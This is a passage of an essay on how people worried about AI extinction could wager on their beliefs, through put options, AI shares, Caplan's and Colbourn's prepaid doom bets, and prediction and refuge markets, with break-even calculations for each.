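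A slow take-off leaves more time for cyberattacks, job losses or political panic to push market prices down. Prices still might not fall, since AI companies might earn record profits while people gradually lose control of them. In a fast take-off, prices might rise until the catastrophe.

### AI shares as the alternative bet

Many people who worry about AI say they have already bet on their beliefs by buying shares in AI companies. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, reports that most of the investment advice he has received from people in AI safety was optimistic. They told him to buy Nvidia, which paid off well. Some recommended call options on index funds, which pay if share prices rise above a set level before a set date.

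Yglesias explains that people in AI safety generally believe that AI will become transformative and that it might kill everyone. The first belief matters most for investment, and AI optimists share it. In financial terms, the opposite of the safety view is that AI is a bubble. Yglesias finds it a little embarrassing that the safety view isn't easier to distinguish from optimism, and he predicted that his answer wouldn't satisfy Cowen.

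Cowen had already rejected long positions as evidence. He argued that people who own shares can be completely wrong about AI and still earn a normal return, so short positions are what "reveal your true soul". That is a fair objection to Nvidia shares, and Krishnan likewise says that buying Nvidia is a bet on AI becoming important, not on it becoming deadly. The objection is weaker for call options that need a rapid rise, because the buyer loses the whole premium if the rise doesn't come. Someone who buys such calls every year is spending money on a belief in rapid AI progress, though the calls aren't evidence that they fear extinction.

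AI shares work better as a bet on a slow take-off than on a fast one. If AI companies grow for five years before the end point, their shareholders can sell and spend the money during that time. If a laboratory secretly goes from ordinary AI to superintelligence in ten weeks, the shares may hardly move before the end point. People who have made money from Nvidia so far were right about demand for AI chips, but their gains are very little evidence of how fast a take-off would be.

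### What money is worth near the end

Some believers ask why they would need money if the world is ending. In a slow take-off, they could spend it on safety research, lobbying or their families for several years, but in a fast one, even a large payout might arrive too late to hire anyone or change a law.

Cowen's answer is that puts cost a believer almost nothing if the world ends suddenly. Someone who buys them out of savings and then dies hasn't consumed any less than they otherwise would have, provided they would never have spent that money. Nearly all the cost comes if the world doesn't end, because the buyer has then lost the premiums and has to live without them.

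Believers could instead spend more now, or stop saving for retirement. The Model Thinking essay finds that how much more they should spend depends on their risk aversion. In a standard model, savers with a risk aversion of 1 who discount the future by 2% a year should spend 2% of their wealth each year. A 10% yearly chance of doom raises this to 12%. With a risk aversion of 4, the same danger adds only 2.5 percentage points. Two people with the same fear can therefore sensibly change their spending by very different amounts.

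Spending now, like borrowing, doesn't depend on when other investors come to the same view. But it is poor evidence of belief because, as a reader of Krishnan's post pointed out, people have always found weak excuses for not saving for retirement.

### The break-even calculation

Wiblin also objected that nobody knows when a catastrophe would come. Cowen replied that people who expect calamities within ten years, and see the evidence accumulating, should buy some puts even if they are unsure of the timing. They don't need ten-year puts, because they can buy new ones as the old ones expire.

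Whether this is a good idea depends mostly on how often a take-off would let the buyer collect. Suppose a put costs $1,000, lasts a year, and pays $20,000 if share prices crash. The buyer thinks there is a 10% chance each year that a take-off begins. Let w be the share of take-offs in which prices fall within the usable window. The expected payout each year is

0.10 × w × $20,000 = $2,000 × w

The buyer breaks even when the expected payout equals the $1,000 premium, which requires w to be 50%. If w is 10%, the expected payout is $200 and the buyer loses $800 a year on average.

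Now suppose that prices fall in time in 80% of slow take-offs and 10% of fast ones. These figures are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on the speed someone expects:

| Chance that a take-off is fast | w | Expected payout | Average result after the premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | $1,600 | $600 gain |
| 20% | 66% | $1,320 | $320 gain |
| 50% | 45% | $900 | $100 loss |
| 80% | 24% | $480 | $520 loss |
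| 100% | 10% | $200 | $800 loss |

On these numbers, Cowen's advice makes sense for someone who mostly expects slow take-offs but not for someone who mostly expects fast ones, even if both are equally afraid of AI. The assumption that prices fall in time in 80% of slow take-offs is probably generous, since AI could lift share prices throughout one. If the figure were only 40%, the put would lose money on average, however likely a slow take-off was.

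Someone can think AI is one of the greatest dangers in the world and still find these puts too expensive, because the yearly probability of catastrophe matters just as much as w. At 5% a year, w has to be 100% for the buyer to break even, and below 5% no value of w is high enough. The worried group in the Forecasting Research Institute's study gave a median forecast of 20% by 2100, which is about 0.3% a year if the risk is spread evenly. At that rate, a put that paid only in AI catastrophes would have to return more than 300 times its price to break even, even if every catastrophe gave investors plenty of warning.

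The calculation leaves out ordinary crashes, and including them makes Cowen's case much stronger. A put on the whole market pays out in a crash whether the cause is AI, a banking crisis or a virus. If there is a separate 3% chance each year of an ordinary crash that pays $20,000, it adds $600 to the expected payout. Take-offs then need to contribute only the other $400, so the break-even w falls from 50% to 20%. At a w of 10%, the buyer loses an average of $200 a year, which is fairly cheap insurance.

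But a profit from an ordinary crash wouldn't show that the buyer was right about AI. In *Ok to Panic Re an AI/Stock Market Crash?*, Kotlikoff (2026) noted on 1 November that the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, had fallen 8% since 6 October. The Jerusalem Post's *AI investors hedge against losses amid tech stock selloff* reported that as AI shares fell, investors bought puts and credit-default swaps (contracts that pay if a borrower defaults) to protect their earlier gains. These investors were afraid of losing money and would have bought the same puts even if they had never heard of extinction risk.

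A dollar may also be worth more or less to the buyer when the put pays than it is today. If it is worth half as much, because the buyer has only three weeks left to spend it, w has to be 100%. If the buyer also loses a job in the crash and each dollar is worth twice as much, 25% is enough. The calculation also assumes that the exchange stays open and the seller pays, which is less certain if AI has caused the crash by attacking banks.

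### What waiting costs

With a 10% chance each year, the average wait for a take-off is ten years, so the buyer pays $10,000 in premiums on average. There is a 12% chance that the wait is more than twenty years, in which case the premiums add up to at least the $20,000 payout. In the growth models, the wait can be much longer than this if the returns to research effort are only slightly above 1.

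The buyer also gives up what the premiums could have earned. If shares return 7% a year, $1,000 invested at the start of each year grows to about $14,800 after ten years. The $5,000 a year that Cowen suggests would take more than a third of the expected yearly gain on savings of $200,000, but less than 4% of the gain on $2 million. So the proposal makes more sense for rich people than for a typical AI safety researcher.

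Someone who buys a new put every year also has to pay that year's price. If a scare over AI doubles the price to $2,000 while the payout and the yearly chance stay the same, the buyer in the main example needs a w of 100% to break even. People who wait for clearer evidence may therefore find that others have already seen it and pushed up the price.

In 2024 Cowen also suggested going "long volatility", which means betting that prices will swing more. An investor can lose a lot of money this way while waiting for a crash. Funds that hold VIX futures usually lose money in calm markets, because futures for later months tend to cost more than the index itself. Suppose a fund pays 20 for a contract when the VIX is at 17. If the VIX doesn't move, the contract loses value as it gets closer to expiring, and the fund might have to sell it for 18, a 10% loss, and buy another for 20.

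One such fund, VIXM, lost about 90% of its value in roughly five years, or about 37% a year. A fund that has fallen that far must rise tenfold to recover. When Covid-19 arrived, VIXM rose only to its level of about three and a half years earlier. Anyone who had held it for longer than that as protection against a disaster still had a loss.

Professional investors have the same problem with dates. In August 2026, with the S&P 500 at a new high, Morningstar reported that Michael Burry, who became famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, had replaced his Nvidia puts with ones expiring in June 2027. He was also still shorting Palantir, a software company whose shares had just risen 29% in a day. That rise would cost someone with a $10,000 short position $2,900.

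Krishnan suggests that someone with a few million dollars could ask a bank to write a special contract, with premiums that continue until a defined AI disaster happens. That would remove the expiry date, but the buyer would still have to keep paying, agree with the bank on what counts as a disaster, and hope the bank survived it.

### Why informed traders hold back

Some of Cowen's critics say that markets are bad at pricing unusual long-term risks. He answers that this is a reason to buy puts, since they must be underpriced. But it is a reason to buy only if other investors correct the mistake before the buyer runs out of money or time, and two well-known finance papers explain why they may not.

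Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997), start from the fact that professional traders mostly invest other people's money. Clients can't easily tell whether a trader is wrong or merely early, so they judge by recent results. If a wrong price becomes more wrong, the trader loses money and clients withdraw their savings just when the trade has become most attractive. Traders who foresee this make smaller bets from the start.

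A fund that spent 5% of its clients' money on AI puts each year would have lost nearly a fifth of that money after four quiet years. Most of its clients would probably have left by then, perhaps rightly. Big swings can also hurt traders who expect AI to do well. Cowen mentions that Situational Awareness, a hedge fund focused on AI, lost $35 billion in two weeks in July 2026.

Shleifer and Vishny's argument helps explain why share prices might not reflect a real danger. It doesn't give individual believers a reason not to bet, because they can spend $1,000 of their own money on a put without asking any clients.

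Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier, in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2003), describe a different difficulty, which would remain even if traders used only their own money. In their model, traders learn one after another that shares are overpriced, but none knows how many others have already found out. The price keeps rising until enough of them have sold, and then it falls, so each trader wants to stay in the market and sell just before the rest.

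Suppose one large trader discovers each week that the market is overpriced, prices rise 2% a week, and a crash needs six sellers. If the first trader sells immediately, they miss at least five weeks of gains, or about 10%. They would rather wait, and so would the others, so prices can keep rising even after all six know they are too high. A dramatic public event may end the rise by signaling everyone to sell at the same time.

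This weakens Cowen's claim that if prices don't fall in advance, nobody new has been persuaded, because many investors could be persuaded and still wait for each other. In a take-off lasting several years, a delay of a few months would do little harm to someone holding puts, but in timeline B, waiting five weeks would take investors past the end point. However, the model describes overpriced shares, and shares in an AI company on the verge of superintelligence might be worth their full price until the end.

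### What a missing short position reveals

Cowen suspects that believers don't buy puts because, deep down, they expect AI to do significant harm but nothing truly terrible. He also wonders whether the dramatic version of the fear holds their social group together, so that they would hate to replace it with a worry as dull as $100 billion in extra cybersecurity costs. Both may be true of some people. But someone who expects a fast take-off would also expect to lose money on puts, which is a simpler reason not to buy them.

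Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that someone who predicts a fast take-off is sincere. If 90% of sincere people who make this prediction and 98% of insincere ones hold no short position, learning that this person holds none should lower the listener's confidence only to 48%. The missing position is stronger evidence of insincerity if the person also says that AI will cause a visible crash months before the end. If only half of the sincere people who say this hold no short position, the same discovery should lower the listener's confidence to 34%.

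Even then, many sincere people never get round to buying insurance they agree is sensible. Someone who feared nuclear war in the 1960s but kept paying into an ordinary pension wasn't necessarily lying about the fear.

Cowen would learn more by asking believers what they expect share prices to do in the last year before a catastrophe. Anyone who gives a crash a 10% chance each year and has money to spare should be able to explain why they own no put options. Expecting prices to rise until the last week would explain it, but would also remove one of the few ways other people could check the forecast beforehand.

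## The Caplan–Yudkowsky bet, paid in advance

Someone who buys a put needs prices to fall while there is still time to spend the money. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky agreed on a bet without this problem. Caplan paid Yudkowsky at the start, and Yudkowsky must pay back twice as much if humanity survives until 2030. Caplan (2017) published the terms, which Yudkowsky had written:

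| Term | What they agreed |
|---|---|
| Payment at the start | Caplan pays $100 before 1 February 2017 |
| Repayment | Yudkowsky pays $200, adjusted for consumer prices, if non-aligned AI has not ended the world before midnight GMT at the start of 1 January 2030 |
| Failure of the price index | They choose another index or ask a third party |
| Survivors | Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface |
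| End of the world | No biological humans remain on the surface, and an AGI outside human control is wasting most of the resources humanity could have used in space |
| Deliberate destruction | Caplan wins if somebody who controls an AGI uses it to end the world on purpose |
| Doubts about reality | Yudkowsky can't claim victory because we might live in a simulation or an AGI might be deceiving us |
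| Death of either man | The debt passes to their heirs, but Yudkowsky's main heir owes nothing unless they inherit more than $200 from him |

Caplan sent the $100 by PayPal. Under the rule about survivors, Yudkowsky loses if an AI takes over in 2028 but leaves a few thousand people alive. He also loses if an AI kills everyone in February 2030. Caplan said he would have been happy to bet on the end of the world from any cause, since he couldn't collect after an asteroid strike either.

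In timeline B, investors who were right have three weeks to use their winnings, whereas Yudkowsky had nearly thirteen years to use his $100. He only has to spend it before the world ends, whether or not anyone else ever recognises a take-off.

The bet has the same payments as a loan repaid in full on the last day. The economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment on Caplan's post how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody repays a mortgage after the world ends. iter.ca's *Loans are bets on doom* adds that a utopia would have nearly the same effect as extinction, because Yudkowsky would still owe $200 but wouldn't miss it.

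### The break-even probability

Money doubles in thirteen years if it grows by about 5.5% a year. Both sums are adjusted for inflation, so 5.5% is a real interest rate. Caplan therefore described the bet as mainly a bet that real rates would stay below 5.5%. He thought rates that high were very unlikely, but still far more likely than the end of the world.

Suppose a pessimist can earn 2% a year after inflation. At that rate $100 grows to about $129 by 2030, so the pessimist considers $100 now to be worth $129 then. If p is the probability that the world ends first, the expected repayment is $200 × (1 − p). The pessimist breaks even when

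200 × (1 − p) = 129, so p ≈ 35%

That is about 3.3% a year, close to the gap between the two interest rates.

The pessimist might also fail to repay even if the world survives. A 10% chance of this cuts expected repayment by a tenth, so the bet becomes attractive at a lower probability of doom.

| Real return the pessimist could earn | Certain to pay | 10% chance of not paying | 20% chance of not paying |
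|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 44% | 38% |
| 2% | 35% | 28% | 19% |
| 4% | 17% | 7% | 0% |
| 5.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Someone who accepts these terms might therefore think the chance of doom is 40%. Or they might think it is 10%, but have good uses for the cash and be a little careless about debts. Caplan thinks the chance is near zero. To break even against a 2% return elsewhere, he needs only a 65% chance that Yudkowsky pays.

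The calculation assumes that the pessimist spends the $100 and has no cheaper source of cash. Investing the $100 at 2% would be pointless, because the pessimist would have $129 and owe $200 if the world survived, and the money would be useless if it didn't. A pessimist with savings should spend $100 of those instead, which would leave them $129 poorer in 2030 if the world survived, compared with $200 poorer under the bet. Spending savings or taking an ordinary loan at 2% is therefore better than the bet, whatever the probability of doom.

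### Larger bets and the problem of trust

Readers made this objection to a much larger bet in June 2024. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Vasco Grilo (2024) describes giving €10,000 to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of more powerful AI. In return Greg Colbourn, who supports PauseAI, must pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028 if he or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. The implied real interest rate is about 21% a year.

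One reader told Colbourn that he would do better to borrow the money and donate it himself. Colbourn answered that he had no stable income and couldn't get a bank loan. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at around 10%, though the rate might rise above 15%. Even 15% is less than 21%, so the cost of borrowing doesn't fully explain why he accepted.

Colbourn gave other reasons. He wanted to show publicly that he was serious, and he thought that money for PauseAI in 2024 would do more than twice as much good as the same money in 2028. He also expected his risky investments to more than double if the world survived. According to Grilo, Colbourn's median date for extinction was a little after January 2028, so he expected to lose slightly on the bet itself. Other readers thought it was bad practice to take a bet for publicity while expecting to lose it, because this makes bets less useful as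 evidence of what people believe. Their objection is reasonable, though Colbourn was open about his motives.

These bets also depend heavily on trust. A pessimist who expects to die before repayment is due has little reason to save money for it. Grilo could otherwise have earned about 5% a year on shares, so the bet was worthwhile for him if Colbourn repaid at least 60% of what he owed, and Grilo expected him to repay 90%.

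Collateral would protect the lender but remove the pessimist's gain. To guarantee $200 in 2030 at 2% interest, Yudkowsky would have had to lock up $155 in 2017. He would have received $100 from the bet, so he would have had $55 less to spend before the end of the world than if he had never bet. A reader on Econlib (2012) noticed a similar problem with doomsday contracts limited to a person's net worth, since that person could spend everything they own. A house is better collateral because its owner can go on living in it. Colbourn offered to bet up to $250,000 and considered using a house this way, but heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract.

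In March 2025 a forum user called Bruce tried to make such deals easier to enforce by writing one as a conditional gift. Bruce gave $5,000 to PauseAI's American branch. Colbourn promised to pay $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation, if more than a billion people were alive on each date. The real interest rate is again about 21%. Because the payments are split, Bruce would learn of a default earlier and might lose less. Bruce published the deal as a template but warned that it didn't guarantee enforcement.

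Caplan has since made his own bet with Colbourn, described in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026). He paid $250 for a promise of $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until 1 January 2030. The money doubles in less than four years instead of thirteen, so a pessimist who could earn 2% a year needs to put the probability of doom at about 46% to break even. Caplan thinks these terms are much better for him than those of the 2017 bet. But he points out that pessimists should now find his defeat easier to foresee, because AI has advanced faster than most people expected.

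### What the 2017 bet reveals

The original $100 is weak evidence of what Yudkowsky believed. One reader of Caplan's post mocked using a trivial sum to prove sincerity about the fate of the world. Another thought the biggest uncertainty was whether both men would remember the bet in 2030 and bother to settle it. In the discussion of *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, a reader argued that the size of a stake relative to the person's income shows how serious they are. By that standard, a few thousand dollars from a student could show more seriousness than $100,000 from a millionaire.

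Yudkowsky also said that the bet didn't necessarily represent a firm forecast. He had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars in 2016, one of them against AlphaGo. Caplan had never lost a public bet, and Yudkowsky joked that he would exploit this record by having Caplan bet on humanity's survival. He acknowledged that people might draw conclusions from his choice of 2030, because survival until then had seemed the most he could reasonably ask for. Cotra later treated the bet as a sign that Yudkowsky was confident about timing, but this seems to read too much into it.

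The bet tests whether humanity survives to a certain date, though nobody would be left to observe the outcome that proved the pessimist right. Suppose one person gives doom by 2030 a 35% chance and another gives it none. Survival is about 1.5 times as likely on the optimist's view, so someone evenly split between the two views should become about 61% confident in the optimist's if humanity survives. This 1.5-fold change in odds is smaller than the twofold change from the Olympiad gold.

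The result would also provide almost no evidence about the speed of take-off. Humanity could survive until 2030 because AI progress was slow, or because a fast take-off was not going to start until 2031. If an AI ended the world in 2029, Yudkowsky would keep the $100 whether the take-off had lasted ten years or ten days. He would also keep it if a virus unrelated to AI killed everyone, although he would have lost under the written terms.

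*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of an August 2026 bet that comes closer to testing speed. William MacAskill and two others win if inflation-adjusted American output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, in any quarter up to the end of 2033. Measuring from the peak excludes ordinary recoveries from recessions. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho, so it breaks even if its probability of winning is 20%.

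That bet would show whether growth had become explosive, but a slow take-off could produce explosive growth as easily as a fast one. Nobody pays until official figures settle the bet, so in timeline B the winners would never receive their money.

### Markets on extinction

A prediction market lets people trade shares that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, and the price normally gives a rough estimate of the event's probability. This fails for extinction because nobody would be alive to collect on a "yes" share. Suppose a "no" share costs 90 cents and pays $1 if humanity survives. Ignoring interest, even a trader who puts extinction at 50% should buy it, because they gain ten cents if humanity survives and would have no use for the 90 cents if it doesn't. Traders should therefore buy "no" whatever they believe about the risk, and the price of "yes" should fall towards zero.

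Prices on Manifold don't always fall that far, because people trade there with play money and some want to express an opinion. LessWrong user Scrooge McDuck compares these markets to opinion polls, and says even betting "no" is unattractive when traders can earn more elsewhere than by waiting years for a small gain. A reader of a post by Kendiukhov, who created several such markets, called the markets polls weighted by how much play money each trader has.

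In 2007, Yudkowsky proposed a market in prepaid bets, in which people who expected an early apocalypse would receive yearly payments until their date passed, and would then pay back more. Hanson objected that it would be hard to separate beliefs about the apocalypse from everything else that affects interest rates, and Yudkowsky gave up the idea. Ten years later, Caplan described his bet with Yudkowsky as mostly about interest rates.

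In *Refuge Markets*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson instead proposes trading something that stays valuable until just before a disaster. He imagines tickets for particular dates, each admitting the holder to a shelter stocked with food and power. People would pay more for a ticket if they thought a disaster was likely around its date.

Ticket prices would also depend on interest rates and people's wealth. In *Compare Refuge, Resort*, Hanson therefore pairs each shelter with a nearby resort that is about as comfortable but gives little protection. If a week at the resort costs $1,000 and a week in the shelter costs $1,500, buyers are paying $500 for protection. If they value being saved at $1 million, they think the shelter has about a 0.05% chance of saving them that week. Hanson would also sell tickets valid only if a government adopts a certain policy, to find out whether traders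 think the policy makes disaster more likely.

The shelter-ticket idea suits pandemics better than a fast AI take-off. In *Bets on an Extreme Future*, Fox objects that the tickets are useful only if shelters help, holders have time to reach them, and people still honour tickets. Yudkowsky's foom fails the first condition, since an AI trying to kill everyone could presumably open a shelter. A ticket would then be worth little more than ordinary lodging, even if every trader expected the foom next week.

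Scrooge McDuck tries to avoid the problem by running markets on smaller AI disasters, which leave people alive to collect. In wars and plagues, small disasters are much more common than huge ones, and the prices might follow a similar curve for AI. But somebody has to decide which deaths AI caused, for instance if a laboratory uses it to design a virus that later escapes. The prices are also weak evidence about extinction if, as some believers in a fast take-off expect, AI goes almost directly from killing a few people to killing everyone. Scrooge McDuck questions whether these believers have enough evidence to be so sure.

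Some forum users would bet on policies that make survival more likely, such as a moratorium on data centres. A pessimist who wins such a bet is more likely to live to spend the money. But the price of the bet would mainly reflect how likely politicians are to pass the policy.

Traders could also bet on what people will believe later. Fox suggests betting on how people will bet when they are closer to the event and presumably know more. One of Kendiukhov's markets is on whether Yudkowsky will ever say he is more than 50% sure that AI will kill everyone within a year. "Yes" holders could collect the day after he said it, but they would be betting on what Yudkowsky will say rather than on whether AI will kill everyone.

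*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) develops a formal version. Forecasters give probabilities in turn, and after each forecast the market has a fixed chance of closing. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee. Everyone else earns money if they moved the forecast closer to the final one and loses money if they moved it away. For example, if someone raises the forecast from 10% to 20% and the final forecast is 25%, they score about +0.08. If the final forecast is 10%, they score about −0.04.

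The last forecaster has seen everyone else's forecast, so the final forecast can be used in place of the actual outcome. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that if everyone else reports honestly, each forecaster does best by reporting honestly too. The forecasters can be paid immediately, without waiting to find out whether the world ends.

But the proof requires forecasters to have the same prior beliefs and differ only in what they have learned since. People who disagree about AI risk don't fit that description well. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, weeks of discussion barely brought the worried and sceptical groups closer. If such people took turns in this market, the final forecast could depend mostly on which group the last forecaster came from.
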